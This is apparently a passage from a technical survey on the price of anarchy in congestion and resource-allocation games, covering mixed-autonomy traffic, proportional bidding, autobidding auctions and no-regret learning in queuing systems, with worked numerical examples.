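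A designer can often stop the cycling by having agents ignore small gains. The heavy agent above saves only 3 per cent by moving, so the game settles if that agent ignores savings of that size. *On approximate pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games with polynomial latencies* (Caragiannis and Fanelli, 2019) proves that with polynomial costs of degree d, agents always settle if each moves only when this cuts its cost by more than a factor of d. With quadratic costs, this means moving only to save more than half. The paper also shows that, in the quadratic case, some outcome in which no agent could save that much costs at most 1.5 times the optimum, although agents acting on their own may not reach it.

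Fixed differences in size are easier to handle if agents can divide their load between resources. *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (2026) notes that an agent of size w then behaves like an agent of size 1 with w times as much load to place. This rescaling doesn't change the agent's best choices.

### Ordinary and autonomous vehicles on two roads

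In a weighted game, an agent that adds more load also has more weight in the social cost. This does not hold in road traffic, where an ordinary car may take up more space than an autonomous one in a platoon, but a minute's delay counts the same for both.

Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani (2018), in *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, give an example with two roads and a continuum of vehicles, one unit of each type. If x is the ordinary traffic on a road and y the autonomous traffic, the delays are

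road 1: kx + y
road 2: x + ky

with k at least 1. Road 1 could be a motorway where autonomous vehicles need less space, and road 2 a residential street where they keep longer gaps to protect pedestrians.

Suppose all the ordinary vehicles take road 1 and all the autonomous ones take road 2. Both roads have a delay of k, so no vehicle gains by switching, and the total delay is 2k. If the two types swap roads, both delays fall to 1 and the total is 2, which is optimal. The price of anarchy is therefore k, which has no upper limit.

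The optimum is also an equilibrium, and many others lie between it and the worst one. Whenever each road carries one unit of traffic in total, the delays on the two roads are equal and no vehicle can shorten its delay by switching. An even mix of both types on both roads gives a total delay of k + 1. If an ordinary and an autonomous vehicle swapped roads at the worst equilibrium, everyone's delay would fall slightly, but neither vehicle would gain by moving first.

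For networks of any layout, Lazar and colleagues define k as the largest ratio, on any road, between the space that one type takes up and the space that the other does. If delays are polynomials of degree at most σ, the price of anarchy is at most the smaller of

k^σ/(1 − ξ) and 1/(1 − kξ), where ξ = σ/(σ + 1)^((σ+1)/σ)

and the second expression applies only if kξ is below 1. For affine delays ξ is 1/4, so the limits are 4k/3 and 4/(4 − k). Their 2017 paper had only the second of these, which gives no limit once k reaches 4.

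The proof of the first limit replaces the two types with a single type and chooses delay functions that give every road the same delay as at the original equilibrium. For affine delays, the usual limit of 4/3 applies to this simpler network. Its optimal total delay is at most k times the true optimum, because no vehicle takes up more than k times as much space as another on the same road. Multiplying the two factors gives 4k/3.

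The bound assumes that each vehicle is negligibly small, that the two types are mixed at random, and that both types have the same delay on a road, which depends only on the traffic on that road. It covers both autonomous vehicles that can follow any vehicle closely and those that can follow only each other closely. It doesn't cover jams in which dense traffic barely moves, because delay in the model rises only with flow.

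At k = 2.5, the realistic value for platoons, the limit with affine delays is 2.67, and the two-road example reaches a ratio of 2.5. The standard formula for road delay uses a fourth power, which increases the limit to about 84. Raising both delays in the two-road example to the fourth power gives a ratio of 39. Real roads also have a free-flow travel time, which the example leaves out and which would lower the ratio.

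### When autonomous vehicles always take less space

The two-road example depends on autonomous vehicles taking up more space than ordinary ones on road 2. Lazar and colleagues call this two-sided asymmetry. If autonomous vehicles never take up more space than ordinary ones on any road, the asymmetry is one-sided. The ratio can still grow without limit, but more slowly in their example.

With k = 4, their one-sided example amounts to 500 ordinary and 1,000 autonomous cars. A wide road always takes 1 minute, and a narrow one takes (4x + y)/3000 minutes. If everyone takes the narrow road, each trip takes a minute and the total is 1,500 minutes. If the ordinary cars move to the wide road, they still take a minute each, but the autonomous cars now need only 20 seconds. The total falls to 833 minutes, so the ratio is 1.8. In general the ratio in this example is 1 + k/(2√k + 1):

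| k | Limit for any network, affine delays | Two-sided example | One-sided example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.52 |
| 2.5 | 2.67 | 2.50 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 5.33 | 4.00 | 1.80 |
| 100 | 133 | 100 | 5.76 |

These results leave the worst case for one-sided networks somewhere between the last column and the general limit.

The one-sided ratio grows because the social cost counts all cars equally, even though some take up more space than others. If each ordinary car counted four times, the equilibrium would cost 3,000 and the optimum 2,250, which is Pigou's ratio of 4/3. The same rescaling works on any network where k is the same on every road, so with affine delays the ratio measured this way is at most 4/3.

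*How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State of Traffic Networks?* (Mehr and Horowitz, 2019) proves that if k is the same on every road and all vehicles share an origin and destination, every equilibrium has the same total delay. Under these conditions, replacing ordinary vehicles with autonomous ones never increases that delay. If k differs between roads, equilibria can have different total delays, and making the same replacement can increase delay.

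Several equilibria can occur even when autonomous vehicles take up less space on every road. For example, suppose 2 units of ordinary traffic and 3 units of autonomous traffic choose between two roads with delays 3x + y and 3x + 2y, where x and y are the amounts of ordinary and autonomous traffic on each road. In one equilibrium, all the ordinary vehicles take the first road and all the autonomous ones take the second, so both delays are 6 and the total over all traffic is 30. In another, all the autonomous vehicles and a quarter of the ordinary ones take the first road, so both delays are 4.5 and the total is 22.5.

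### Losing the potential

Unequal effects can also rule out a potential, a quantity that falls by exactly what each selfish mover saves. Suppose that an ordinary car and an autonomous car can each use a road with delay kx + y, where x and y are the numbers of ordinary and autonomous cars on it, or an alternative with a fixed delay. Both start on the alternative. The ordinary car joins the road and has a delay of k, then the autonomous car joins and has a delay of k + 1. The ordinary car then leaves, when its delay is k + 1, and the autonomous car leaves, when its delay is 1. The fixed delays cancel, so the changes in the movers' delays add up to k − 1. A potential would have to rise by the same amount, but it must also return to its starting value because both cars are back where they started. No potential therefore exists unless k is 1.

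Dupont, Petit and Séguret (2026) prove in *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* that a game with a continuum of agents has a potential exactly when the changes cancel around every closed loop of this kind. For smooth costs, any two agents must therefore harm each other equally. The ordinary car adds k to the autonomous car's delay, but the autonomous car adds only 1 to the ordinary car's, so the condition fails.

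Sometimes a fixed weighting of the agents' costs fixes this problem. If the ordinary car's delays are multiplied by k, the changes in the loop add up to zero. Dupont and colleagues note that this always works if congestion everywhere depends on the same single total, such as the road space in use. It also explains why weighted games with affine costs avoid the problem. An agent of size 2 delays an agent of size 1 twice as much as it is delayed in return, and weighting each agent's cost by its size makes the two effects equal. But no single weighting works for the roads with delays kx + y and x + ky, because the first requires extra weight on ordinary cars and the second requires it on autonomous cars.

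Without a potential, agents may still settle into an equilibrium, but the usual proof that they must do so no longer works. Nor does the standard way to calculate an equilibrium, which is to minimise the potential. Dupont and colleagues prove that when a continuum of agents each choose one resource, an equilibrium in which no agent randomises still exists, provided that costs vary continuously and agents' personal preferences differ enough to make ties negligible. If congestion costs also never fall as use rises, the equilibrium is unique.

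A unique equilibrium can still be bad. Suppose that in the first two-road example, all the ordinary drivers slightly prefer road 1 and all the passengers of autonomous cars slightly prefer road 2, with the strength of the preference differing from person to person. The worst outcome is then the only equilibrium, so even the price of stability is close to k.

### Large differences that keep the bound

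Unequal sizes do little to weaken the general guarantee when each agent's cost is weighted by the load it adds. *Price of Anarchy for Congestion and Scheduling Games via Vector Fitting* (Kashaev, 2025) shows that the 2.618 limit holds even if an agent's size differs from one resource to another, provided that its cost on each resource is the load there times its own size there. With these costs, the worst outcome of the two-road example would not be an equilibrium, because an ordinary car on road 1 could reduce its cost from k × k to k by moving to road 2.

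The bound can also hold when size and importance are unrelated, if the resource controls how much agents delay each other. In Kashaev's scheduling model, each job has a processing time and a separate weight, and the social cost is the weighted sum of finishing times. Suppose a ten-hour job and a ten-second job of equal weight share a server. If the server splits its capacity equally until the short job is done, each job delays the other by ten seconds, even though one is 3,600 times as long. When servers share capacity in proportion to weight, the price of anarchy is at most 2.618 for any mix of jobs and any sets of servers they can use.

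Running the short job first would be better for these two jobs, since only the long one would have to wait. In general, once the jobs have chosen their servers, serving them in order of processing time per unit of weight, lowest first, minimises the social cost. But the price of anarchy can then reach 4, because the jobs may choose worse servers. A random order that favours jobs with less processing time per unit of weight limits the price of anarchy to 2, measured against the best assignment under the same rule.

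The bound no longer holds on a road because nothing there limits the harm in this way. Every vehicle has the same delay, even if it takes up hardly any space.

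## Proofs for agents with different goals

Agents of the same size with the same options can still value a resource differently. One program may earn a hundred times as much as another from the same extra bandwidth, and a good allocation gives the bandwidth to the program that earns more. Whether selfish agents reach such an allocation depends on how they claim the resource, which may be by bidding money, spending a fixed budget, or waiting in a queue.

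### Bidding for shares of one resource

In proportional sharing, each agent pays a bid and receives a share of the capacity equal to its share of the total bids. An agent that bids 2 when the bids total 10 gets a fifth. Frank Kelly introduced the scheme for communication networks in 1997 and showed that it maximises welfare if every agent treats the price of capacity as fixed. In *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (2004), Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that agents who realise their own bids push up the price still achieve at least 3/4 of the best possible welfare. Payments don't reduce welfare, because the operator receives them.

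If the capacity is 1, the price p per unit equals the sum of all bids. At a fixed price, a small extra payment would buy 1/p units of capacity for each unit of money. But a higher bid also raises the price of the share d that the agent already holds, so the extra payment buys only (1 − d)/p. An agent therefore raises its bid until

(value to it of one more unit of capacity) · (1 − d) = p

The larger an agent's share, the earlier it stops.

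In the worst case, one large agent values capacity at 1 per unit and very many small agents value it at 1/2. Each small agent has a negligible share, so together they bid the price up to 1/2. The large agent stops raising its bid when 1 − d = 1/2, where d is its share, so it gets half the capacity for a bid of 1/4. Welfare is 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4, whereas giving the large agent everything would produce 1. Doubling its bid would raise the large agent's share only from 1/2 to 2/3 and reduce its benefit minus payment from 1/4 to 1/6.

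The proof that the ratio is never lower assumes that benefits are concave, meaning that each extra unit of capacity is worth no more than the one before. Johari and Tsitsiklis replace each agent's benefit curve with a straight line through zero that has the curve's slope at the equilibrium. The equilibrium stays the same, because the condition above depends only on slopes, and the ratio can only get worse. Now scale the values so that the highest is 1 per unit, and let d be the share of the agent with that value. The price is then 1 − d, and every other agent that receives capacity values it at the price or more. Therefore

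equilibrium welfare ≥ d · 1 + (1 − d) · (1 − d)

The right-hand side is lowest at d = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The optimum is 1.

Proportional sharing loses no efficiency when all agents are identical. With at least two agents, the game has only one equilibrium, so agents with the same benefit curve must receive equal shares; otherwise, swapping two of their bids would give a second equilibrium. If that curve is concave, equal shares among identical agents are also optimal. Any loss in proportional sharing therefore comes from differences between agents, unlike in Pigou's example.

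Differences between agents cause a large loss only if some agent has a large share. If no agent holds more than 1 per cent of the capacity at equilibrium, the factor 1 − d is nearly the same for everyone and the loss is at most 1 per cent, however much the agents' benefits differ. With two agents, the loss is at most about 17 per cent, reached when one values capacity at 1 per unit and the other at about 0.41.

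Johari and Tsitsiklis extended the 3/4 guarantee to networks in which agents bid separately for each link and can divide their traffic between routes. These networks may have no equilibrium. Suppose every agent needs two links in a row and the second has more capacity than the first. Some agent always holds more of the second link than it can use, so it lowers its bid there, and this continues until nobody bids. But then nobody gets any capacity. Johari and Tsitsiklis solved this by letting agents request capacity for free on a link where the others pay nothing.

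The 3/4 bound applies to equilibria in which agents do not randomise. *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations* (2014) adds bounds for agents that randomise or learn, and for agents that do not know one another's benefits. A designer can also change the rule. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026) describes a family of rules between proportional sharing and a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Each rule has a unique equilibrium, and the price of anarchy approaches 1 as the rules get closer to the auction.

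These guarantees assume that agents can afford to bid what the resource is worth to them. Suppose one agent values the whole capacity at 1,000 but has only 0.001 to spend, and another values it at 1 and has plenty of money. The poor agent spends everything it has and gets about 3 per cent of the capacity. Welfare is about 33 out of a possible 1,000, and with more extreme numbers the ratio can be arbitrarily close to zero.

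For this reason, *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users* (Caragiannis, 2017) uses liquid welfare, which counts an agent's benefit only up to its budget. Proportional sharing always achieves at least half of the best liquid welfare, and essentially no other mechanism can guarantee more. In the example it achieves about 97 per cent, because the poor agent's benefit counts for at most 0.001. Liquid welfare therefore leaves out a loss that a designer may care about, for example if the poor agent is a hospital's program and the rich one serves advertisements.

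### Fixed budgets spread over many machines

Feldman, Lai and Zhang (2005), in *A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters*, analysed a shared computer cluster where users have budgets they can spend only on the cluster. Each user divides its budget among the machines and receives a share of each machine in proportion to its bid there. Users value the machines differently, because one user may need a fast processor and another a lot of memory. The efficiency and fairness bounds apply when all users have the same budget and each would get a total value of 1 from having the entire cluster to itself.

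Users in Johari and Tsitsiklis's model hold back their bids to save money, but these users don't, because unspent money is worthless to them. If they all value the machines in the same way, no efficiency is lost, since it doesn't matter who gets which machine. When their preferences differ, a user may spend its spare money on machines that others need more.

Suppose user A values machine 1 at 0.99 and machine 2 at 0.01, while user B has the opposite preferences. In one equilibrium, each user spends 99 per cent of its budget on its favourite machine, and welfare is 99 per cent of the optimum. In another, A spends almost everything on machine 1. Since A hardly bids on machine 2, B can get nearly all of it with 4 per cent of its budget. B spends the other 96 per cent on machine 1, which it barely values, because it has no better use for the money. A therefore gets about half of machine 1, and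 welfare falls to 76 per cent of the optimum. Feldman and colleagues proved that two users always achieve at least 75 per cent.

The guarantee gets worse as the number of users grows. With m users it is of order 1/√m, and the worst case involves generalists and specialists. In one example, there are ten machines, 100 generalists who value every machine at 0.1, and ten specialists who each value a different machine at 1 and the others at nothing. At equilibrium, the generalists spread their budgets evenly and each specialist spends everything on its own machine. The bids on each machine total 11, of which the specialist contributes 1. The specialists therefore get a total value of 10/11, and so do the generalists. The combined value is about 1.8, whereas giving each machine to its specialist would yield 10.

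However, that optimum leaves 100 of the 110 users with nothing, so Feldman and colleagues also measured fairness in two ways. Utility uniformity is the lowest value that any user gets divided by the highest. It is at least 1/m at equilibrium, because any user can secure a fraction 1/m of every machine by splitting its budget across the machines in proportion to the other users' total bids on them. Envy-freeness compares how much a user values its own allocation with how much it values another user's. At equilibrium, every user values its own allocation at least 83 per cent as much as it values any other user's.

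Simulations gave much better results than the worst case. Feldman and colleagues gave 5 to 250 users random preferences over 100 machines and had each user repeatedly choose its best response to the others' bids. The bids settled within about five rounds. Efficiency was around 0.9 regardless of the number of users, envy-freeness was at least 0.97 and utility uniformity was at least 0.65. When users instead bid in proportion to their preferences, the results were fairer but less efficient. The best-response equilibrium was about 50 per cent more efficient than proportional bidding when preferences for different machines were independent, and about 30 per cent more efficient when they were correlated.

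Random preferences rarely produce cases like 100 generalists crowding out ten specialists, so these results provide little evidence about a cluster where most users are flexible and a few depend on a particular machine. The bidding also failed to settle in some simulations where each user could use only a limited number of machines. This happened when there were between one and two competitors per machine, so that one user's change of bid could disrupt another's plans. Overall efficiency stayed high even while the bids kept changing.

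### Queues and allocation without payments

When agents obtain resources by waiting, a queue forms at any resource that too many of them want. *Closed Non-atomic Resource Allocation Games* (Courcoubetis and Dimakis, 2020) studies a continuum of agents who repeatedly choose between tasks, as drivers do on a ride-hailing platform. Each agent maximises its average reward per hour, including the hours it spends waiting.

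Suppose there are 100 couriers and every job takes an hour. One premium job comes up each hour and pays 100, while ordinary jobs are unlimited and pay 1. If all the couriers queue for premium jobs, each gets one every 100 hours and averages 1 per hour, the same as from ordinary work. If some of them took ordinary jobs, the queue would be shorter and queuing would pay more than 1 per hour, so they would return to the queue. The group therefore earns 100 per hour. If one courier did the premium job and the other 99 did ordinary jobs, the group would earn 199 per hour.

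This is close to the worst case for agents of a single type. Courcoubetis and Dimakis put the optimum in the numerator and obtain a price of anarchy of 2, so agents always get at least half of the best total reward. Their proof compares the number of agents working at equilibrium with the total number. The working agents produce as much as that many agents could, and one more worker would add no more than the average reward that everyone already earns. Putting all the waiting agents to work would therefore at most double the total.

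With several types of agent, the price of anarchy has no upper bound. Suppose one task arrives every hour, worth 100 if an expert does it and 1 if a novice does it, and 100 novices and one expert wait in the same queue. The expert gets one task in 101, so the group produces about 2 per hour instead of the 100 it would produce if the expert did every task. The ratio of best possible output to actual output grows without limit as the number of novices and the value of the expert's work increase.

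Waiting time cannot measure how much a task is worth to one agent compared with another. If all the expert's rewards doubled, it would make the same choices, because it only compares its own options with one another. The equilibrium allocation would therefore not change, but the optimum would nearly double. In proportional sharing, by contrast, an agent that values capacity twice as much bids more and gets a larger share.

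Prices for the scarce resource can restore the optimum. In the courier example, a fee of 99 for each premium job makes both kinds of job worth 1 per hour, so no queue forms and the group produces 199. But whoever collects the fee gets 99 of this, and the couriers keep 100, the same as before. Courcoubetis and Dimakis prove that agents of a single type never keep more under these prices than they would earn without them. The couriers would benefit only if they got some of the fees back.

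Agents who neither pay nor queue can only report what they want, as is common when an organisation assigns shifts to employees or university courses to students. Jiang, Vetta and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Anarchy of the Asymmetric One-Sided Allocation Problem*, consider n agents and m items. "Asymmetric" means only that n and m differ, and agents can value the items differently in the symmetric problem too. Each agent's values for the items add up to 1, because without money there is no other common scale.

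Probabilistic Serial, one of the rules that Jiang and colleagues study, treats each item as a cake. All agents eat at the same speed, starting with the item they report as their favourite and moving to their next choice when it runs out. An agent that has eaten 30 per cent of an item has a 30 per cent chance of receiving it.

For example, suppose 100 agents share 100 items and fall into ten groups of ten, each group with a different favourite item. One specialist in each group values only that item, at 1. The other nine agents value every item at about 0.01 and the group's favourite very slightly more. All ten begin with the favourite, so each has a 10 per cent chance of getting it. No agent can gain by reporting different preferences, so this is an equilibrium. The specialists' expected value totals 1 and everyone else's totals about 0.9. Giving the specialists their favourites would raise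 the combined total from about 1.9 to about 10.9 and leave the others almost as well off.

Asking agents for exact values does not solve the problem, because nothing penalizes exaggeration. Jiang and colleagues designed a variant in which agents eat several items at once, at speeds proportional to the values they report. Suppose two agents share two items. Agent A values them at 2/3 and 1/3, and agent B at 1/3 and 2/3. If both report honestly, each gets an expected value of 5/9. But if A claims to want only its favourite, it gets that item with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4, which raises its expected value to 7/12.

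For both rules, Jiang and colleagues prove that the best possible welfare is at most of order √n · log m times the equilibrium welfare. They also prove that no rule that gives every agent the same expected number of items can guarantee a ratio better than order √n. The log m factor may not be needed in exactly this form, but some dependence on the number of items is unavoidable because the ratio can be at least of order log m when there are enough agents. These bounds describe how the loss grows but omit constant factors, so a designer with 20 agents and 50 items cannot use them to calculate the percentage of welfare lost.

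### Automated bidders in advertising auctions

Software now places most bids for online advertising. Deng, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World*, put its share at more than 80 per cent of traffic. An advertiser sets a goal and a program, called an autobidder, then bids in a large number of auctions at the same time. Deng and colleagues distinguish two goals:

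- A profit maximiser, or utility maximiser, maximises the value of what it wins minus what it pays.
- A value maximiser maximises the value of what it wins, provided that its total payment meets a return target.

An advertiser might demand at least $4 of sales for every $1 it spends. A click that brings in $2 of sales is then worth at most $0.50 to it. Defining each value as the most that the advertiser's target allows it to pay gives every value maximiser the same constraint, that its total payment must not exceed its total value. Welfare is the sum of these values, a form of liquid welfare.

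The target applies to the total, so a value maximiser can overpay in one auction if it got a bargain in another. In an example from Deng and colleagues, advertiser 1 values one slot at 1 and a second slot at nothing, while advertiser 2 values only the second slot, at 0.99. Advertiser 1 wins the slot it wants for free, then bids 1 for the slot it doesn't want. Its total payment of 1 still meets its target. Advertiser 2 would have to pay at least 1 for a slot it values at 0.99, which would break its target, so it gets nothing. Welfare is 1 out of a possible 1.99. A profit maximiser in advertiser 1's place would never pay for the useless slot.

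Advertiser 1's behaviour may seem contrived, since it gains nothing from the second slot. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) gives an example in which the overpaying bidder gains a little. Suppose ten slots cost 1 each, and one seller has a product worth 10 and nine products worth 0.01 each. The seller can buy all ten slots and still meet its target, since it pays 10 for a value of 10.09. This keeps out a rival whose products are worth 1 each, although giving the rival nine slots would raise welfare from 10.09 to 19. With more slots, the welfare ratio approaches 1/2 under two standard auction formats in which winners do not pay their own bids.

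For first-price auctions, Deng and colleagues proved that value maximisers always achieve at least half of the best welfare. A value maximiser can safely bid exactly what each slot is worth to it, because its payments then cannot exceed its value. It would win every slot for which no rival bids more than that. At equilibrium, it must get at least as much value as this would bring. For each slot it would still lose, the winner pays more than the slot is worth to it. Applying this to the bidder that values each slot most gives

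equilibrium welfare + total payments ≥ best possible welfare

The targets ensure that total payments are no more than the equilibrium welfare, so twice the equilibrium welfare is at least the optimum.

The argument fails if some bidders maximise profit. They may bid low to save money, even if this means losing slots that they value most. Deng and colleagues proved that the guarantee for a mix of the two types falls to about 0.457, and two bidders are enough to reach it. Suppose a value maximiser wins one slot, worth about 0.55 to it, for free. It then has 0.55 to spend on a slot that is worthless to it but worth 1 to a profit maximiser. It chooses its bids for that slot at random, with probabilities such that bidding any amount x below its highest bid gives the profit maximiser an expected profit of 0.16:

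(chance of winning with a bid of x) · (1 − x) = 0.16

The profit maximiser therefore has no reason to bid more than zero, and it wins only 16 per cent of the time. Expected welfare is 0.16 + 0.55 = 0.71 out of a possible 1.55.

Researchers often compare these results with a guarantee of about 0.865 for profit maximisers alone, from *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* (Jin and Lu, 2022). That paper uses a different model, in which bidders do not know one another's values, and this lack of information causes the loss of efficiency. If bidders know all the values, a Nash equilibrium of a single first-price auction gives the item to a bidder that values it most.

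Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothness Meets Autobidding*, cover all three populations in a single model with known values. Their bounds also hold for the correlated patterns of bids that can arise when bidders learn from repeated auctions. In this model the guarantee for profit maximisers is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632:

| Bidders | First-price, figures often compared | First-price, single model | Second-price |
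|---|---|---|---|
| All maximise value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A mix | 0.457 | 0.457 | 0.50 |
| All maximise profit | 0.865 | 0.632 | 1.00 |

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Deng and colleagues collected the figures for this format from earlier work. The figures assume that no bidder uses a strategy that another strategy always matches or beats. Without this assumption, the ratio can be 0.

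In first-price auctions, a mix of goals has a lower guarantee than either goal alone, but the drop from 0.50 to 0.457 is small. Most of the loss can already occur when every bidder has a return target. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues also allow goals between the two types by having each bidder maximise value minus σ times payment, where σ is 0 for a value maximiser and 1 for a profit maximiser. The guarantee stays at 0.50 as long as no bidder's σ exceeds 0.79, and falls to 0.457 only as the highest σ approaches 1.

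The seller can improve the guarantee by setting a reserve price, a minimum bid for each slot. If every reserve is at least half of what the slot is worth to the bidder that values it most, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues' formulas give guarantees of 0.67 for value maximisers and 0.82 for profit maximisers. Reserves stop a bidder from getting a slot for very little and spending the savings on keeping others out. As the reserves approach the highest values, the guarantees approach 1. The seller would need good predictions of those values, because a reserve that is too high leaves the slot unsold.

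*Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) considers second-price auctions in which all bidders have return targets. Every equilibrium in these auctions achieves at least half of the best possible welfare. The paper proves that finding an equilibrium with a better guarantee is computationally intractable in general, so a platform may be unable to find a much better equilibrium even if one exists.

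All the autobidding guarantees are worst-case bounds, so only measurements can show how much real auctions lose. The guarantees also assume that each advertiser states its true target, although an advertiser may gain by giving its autobidder a false one.

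## Proofs about agents that learn

Programs that bid in advertising auctions, like most software that competes for resources, try something, observe the result and adjust. They do not start at an equilibrium, so a bound on equilibria is useful for them only if it also covers the period of adjustment or if the adjustment ends at an equilibrium. For a large class of learning programs, many of the bounds do hold on average, even if the agents never reach an equilibrium. But the proofs rely on conditions that a real system can violate.

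### No-regret learning

Suppose agents play the same game for many rounds. An agent's regret compares what it paid with what it would have paid by always using one option, if the other agents had still made the choices they actually made:

regret = agent's total cost − total cost of the best single option in hindsight

A program is a no-regret learner if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the other agents do. In multiplicative weights, a standard example, the agent gives each option a weight and chooses options with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round it reduces every option's weight, by more for options that cost more. The step size sets how large these reductions are. With well-chosen step sizes, total regret after T rounds grows only in proportion to √T, so 100 times as many rounds reduce the average regret to a tenth. Other versions work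 for agents that see only the cost of the option they took.

Gaitonde and Tardos (2020), in *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems*, credit Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008) and Roughgarden, among others, with extending price-of-anarchy bounds to these learners. The averaging step in Roughgarden's smoothness proof needs only a small change. Over all rounds, the agents' actual costs can now exceed what they would have paid after switching alone to their options in the optimum, but by no more than their regret. With affine costs, this gives

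average social cost ≤ 5/2 · optimal cost + 3/2 · (sum of the agents' average regrets)

As the regrets shrink, the bound approaches the familiar 5/2. The agents can use different learning programs, and none needs to know the others' options.

This holds even if the agents' choices never settle. Suppose two agents choose between two identical servers, where each user's cost is the number of users on its server. They repeat four rounds: agent 1 uses servers 1, 1, 2, 2 while agent 2 uses servers 2, 1, 1, 2. Each agent's cost averages 1.5 per round. Staying on either server throughout would have cost it the same, so neither agent has any regret. The total cost averages 3 per round and the optimum is 2, a ratio of 1.5.

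The mix of outcomes in this cycle is a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over outcomes in which no agent could lower its expected cost by committing to one option in advance. The average play of no-regret learners always approaches the set of such distributions. This set is larger than the set of Nash equilibria and includes some odd behaviour. Suppose the two agents can reach each server either directly or by a detour that adds 0.4 to their cost. They swap servers every round, so they never use the same one at once, but both always take the detour. Each agent's cost is 1.4 per round. Always going directly to one fixed server would have cost 1 and 2 in alternate rounds, or 1.5 on average, so neither agent has any regret. Yet each could have saved 0.4 in every round by going directly to the server it used in that round.

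Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, prove that learning can produce such play. In some congestion games with linear costs, there are no-regret programs that make every agent choose, in every round, an option that is worse than another whatever the others do. They designed the programs to behave this way, so the result does not show that ordinary no-regret programs would. A stricter test, swap regret, rules out this behavior by checking whether an agent would have gained by replacing one option with another every time it chose the first. The detours also satisfy the 5/2 bound, since their total cost is only 1.4 times the optimum. The bound limits the group's average loss but does little to show whether each agent is behaving sensibly.

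### Queues whose unserved jobs return

The averaging argument also assumes that each round is the same game, unaffected by earlier rounds. This is reasonable for the morning rush hour, because Monday's jam has cleared by Tuesday. But it fails when a busy server turns jobs away, because those jobs come back and add to the load in later rounds.

Gaitonde and Tardos model this with queues, such as network routers, that compete for servers. In each round, each queue receives a new job with a fixed probability, which can differ between queues. Every queue that has jobs sends its oldest one to a server of its choice. Each server attempts only the oldest job it receives and completes it with a fixed probability, its speed. Unfinished jobs return to their queues. A queue learns only whether its own job succeeded.

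Gaitonde and Tardos ask how much extra capacity keeps the expected backlog bounded, instead of using a ratio of costs, because backlogs can grow forever. Apart from some borderline cases, a central scheduler can keep the expected backlog bounded only if, for every k, the k fastest servers together complete more jobs per round than the k busiest queues receive. The main theorem is that no-regret queues also keep it bounded if this condition would still hold with every arrival rate doubled.

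The factor of 2 comes from counting the old jobs cleared over a long period during which k queues have old jobs waiting. The proof pairs each of the k fastest servers with one of these queues. In some rounds a server receives an old job and spends its capacity on the backlog. In the other rounds it receives no old job, so its paired queue could have used it and would have had priority. Since that queue has almost no regret, it must have cleared about as many jobs as it would have by always using this server. The total number of old jobs cleared is therefore at least the capacity the k servers spent on old jobs, and also at least the capacity they did not spend on them, so it is at least half of their total capacity.

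An example from the same paper shows that less than double the capacity may not be enough to keep the backlog from growing forever. Ten queues each receive 0.11 jobs per round. One server completes a job in every round, and nine slow servers each succeed 9 per cent of the time. If every queue always uses the fast server, each clears 0.10 jobs per round, which is better than the 0.09 it would get from a slow one, so no queue has any regret. But 1.1 jobs arrive per round and only one leaves, so the backlog keeps growing. The servers' total capacity is 1.81 jobs per round, about 1.65 times what arrives. This ratio approaches 2 as the number of queues grows.

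These queues are short-sighted because they judge a server only by its current success rate. Gaitonde and Tardos (2020), in *Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems*, let each queue choose fixed probabilities for using the servers to minimise the long-run growth of its own backlog. At any equilibrium between such queues, e/(e − 1) times the capacity (about 1.58 times) is enough.

Their example has two queues, which each receive 0.51 jobs per round, and two servers, a fast one that always succeeds and a slow one that succeeds 49 per cent of the time. If both queues always use the fast server, each clears 0.50 jobs per round and falls behind. If one of them sometimes uses the slow server, both backlogs stay bounded. The other queue then clears its jobs sooner, so its waiting jobs are younger. When the first queue returns to the fast server, its older jobs have priority more often.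 The first queue has regret by the usual measure, because the fast server still looks better at any given time, but it does better in the long run than if it always used the fast server.

The figure of 1.58 is also exact. If many identical queues choose at random among an equal number of identical servers, each server has about a 1/e, or 37 per cent, chance of receiving nothing. About 63 per cent of the capacity is then in use, and 1/0.63 is about 1.58. Unlike the factor of 2, this result is about equilibria, and it does not show that patient programs would learn to reach one.

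Both results depend on servers taking the oldest job first. If a server picks at random among the jobs it receives, no constant amount of extra capacity is enough for no-regret queues. Gaitonde and Tardos construct systems with n queues where the backlog grows even though a central scheduler could handle arrival rates larger by a factor of order n^(1/3). Many queues with few jobs crowd the fast servers, so a queue with many jobs cannot get enough of its jobs through. Priority by age prevents this, though patience does not, because a queue that falls behind gains priority and drives the others to slower servers.

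A little storage at the servers also solves the problem. *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers* (Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues, 2025) studies servers that can each hold one job until they complete it. Servers still choose at random among jobs that arrive together. If every queue receives a job in fewer than half of the rounds, a total capacity of three times the total arrival rate is enough for no-regret queues. Less than twice the arrival rate may not be enough, and the exact factor is unknown.

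The buffer lets a queue use several slow servers at once. Suppose a queue receives a job in half of the rounds and every server succeeds a third of the time. Without buffers, the queue can't keep up however many servers there are, because it can try only one per round. With buffers, it can alternate between two servers, and each works on its stored job while the queue sends the next one to the other. *Strategic Behavior and No-Regret Learning in Queueing Systems* (2023) studies a different model, in which agents decide when to send their jobs and incur a penalty for unfinished ones. Large enough penalties keep that system stable.

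### Worst equilibria that repel learners

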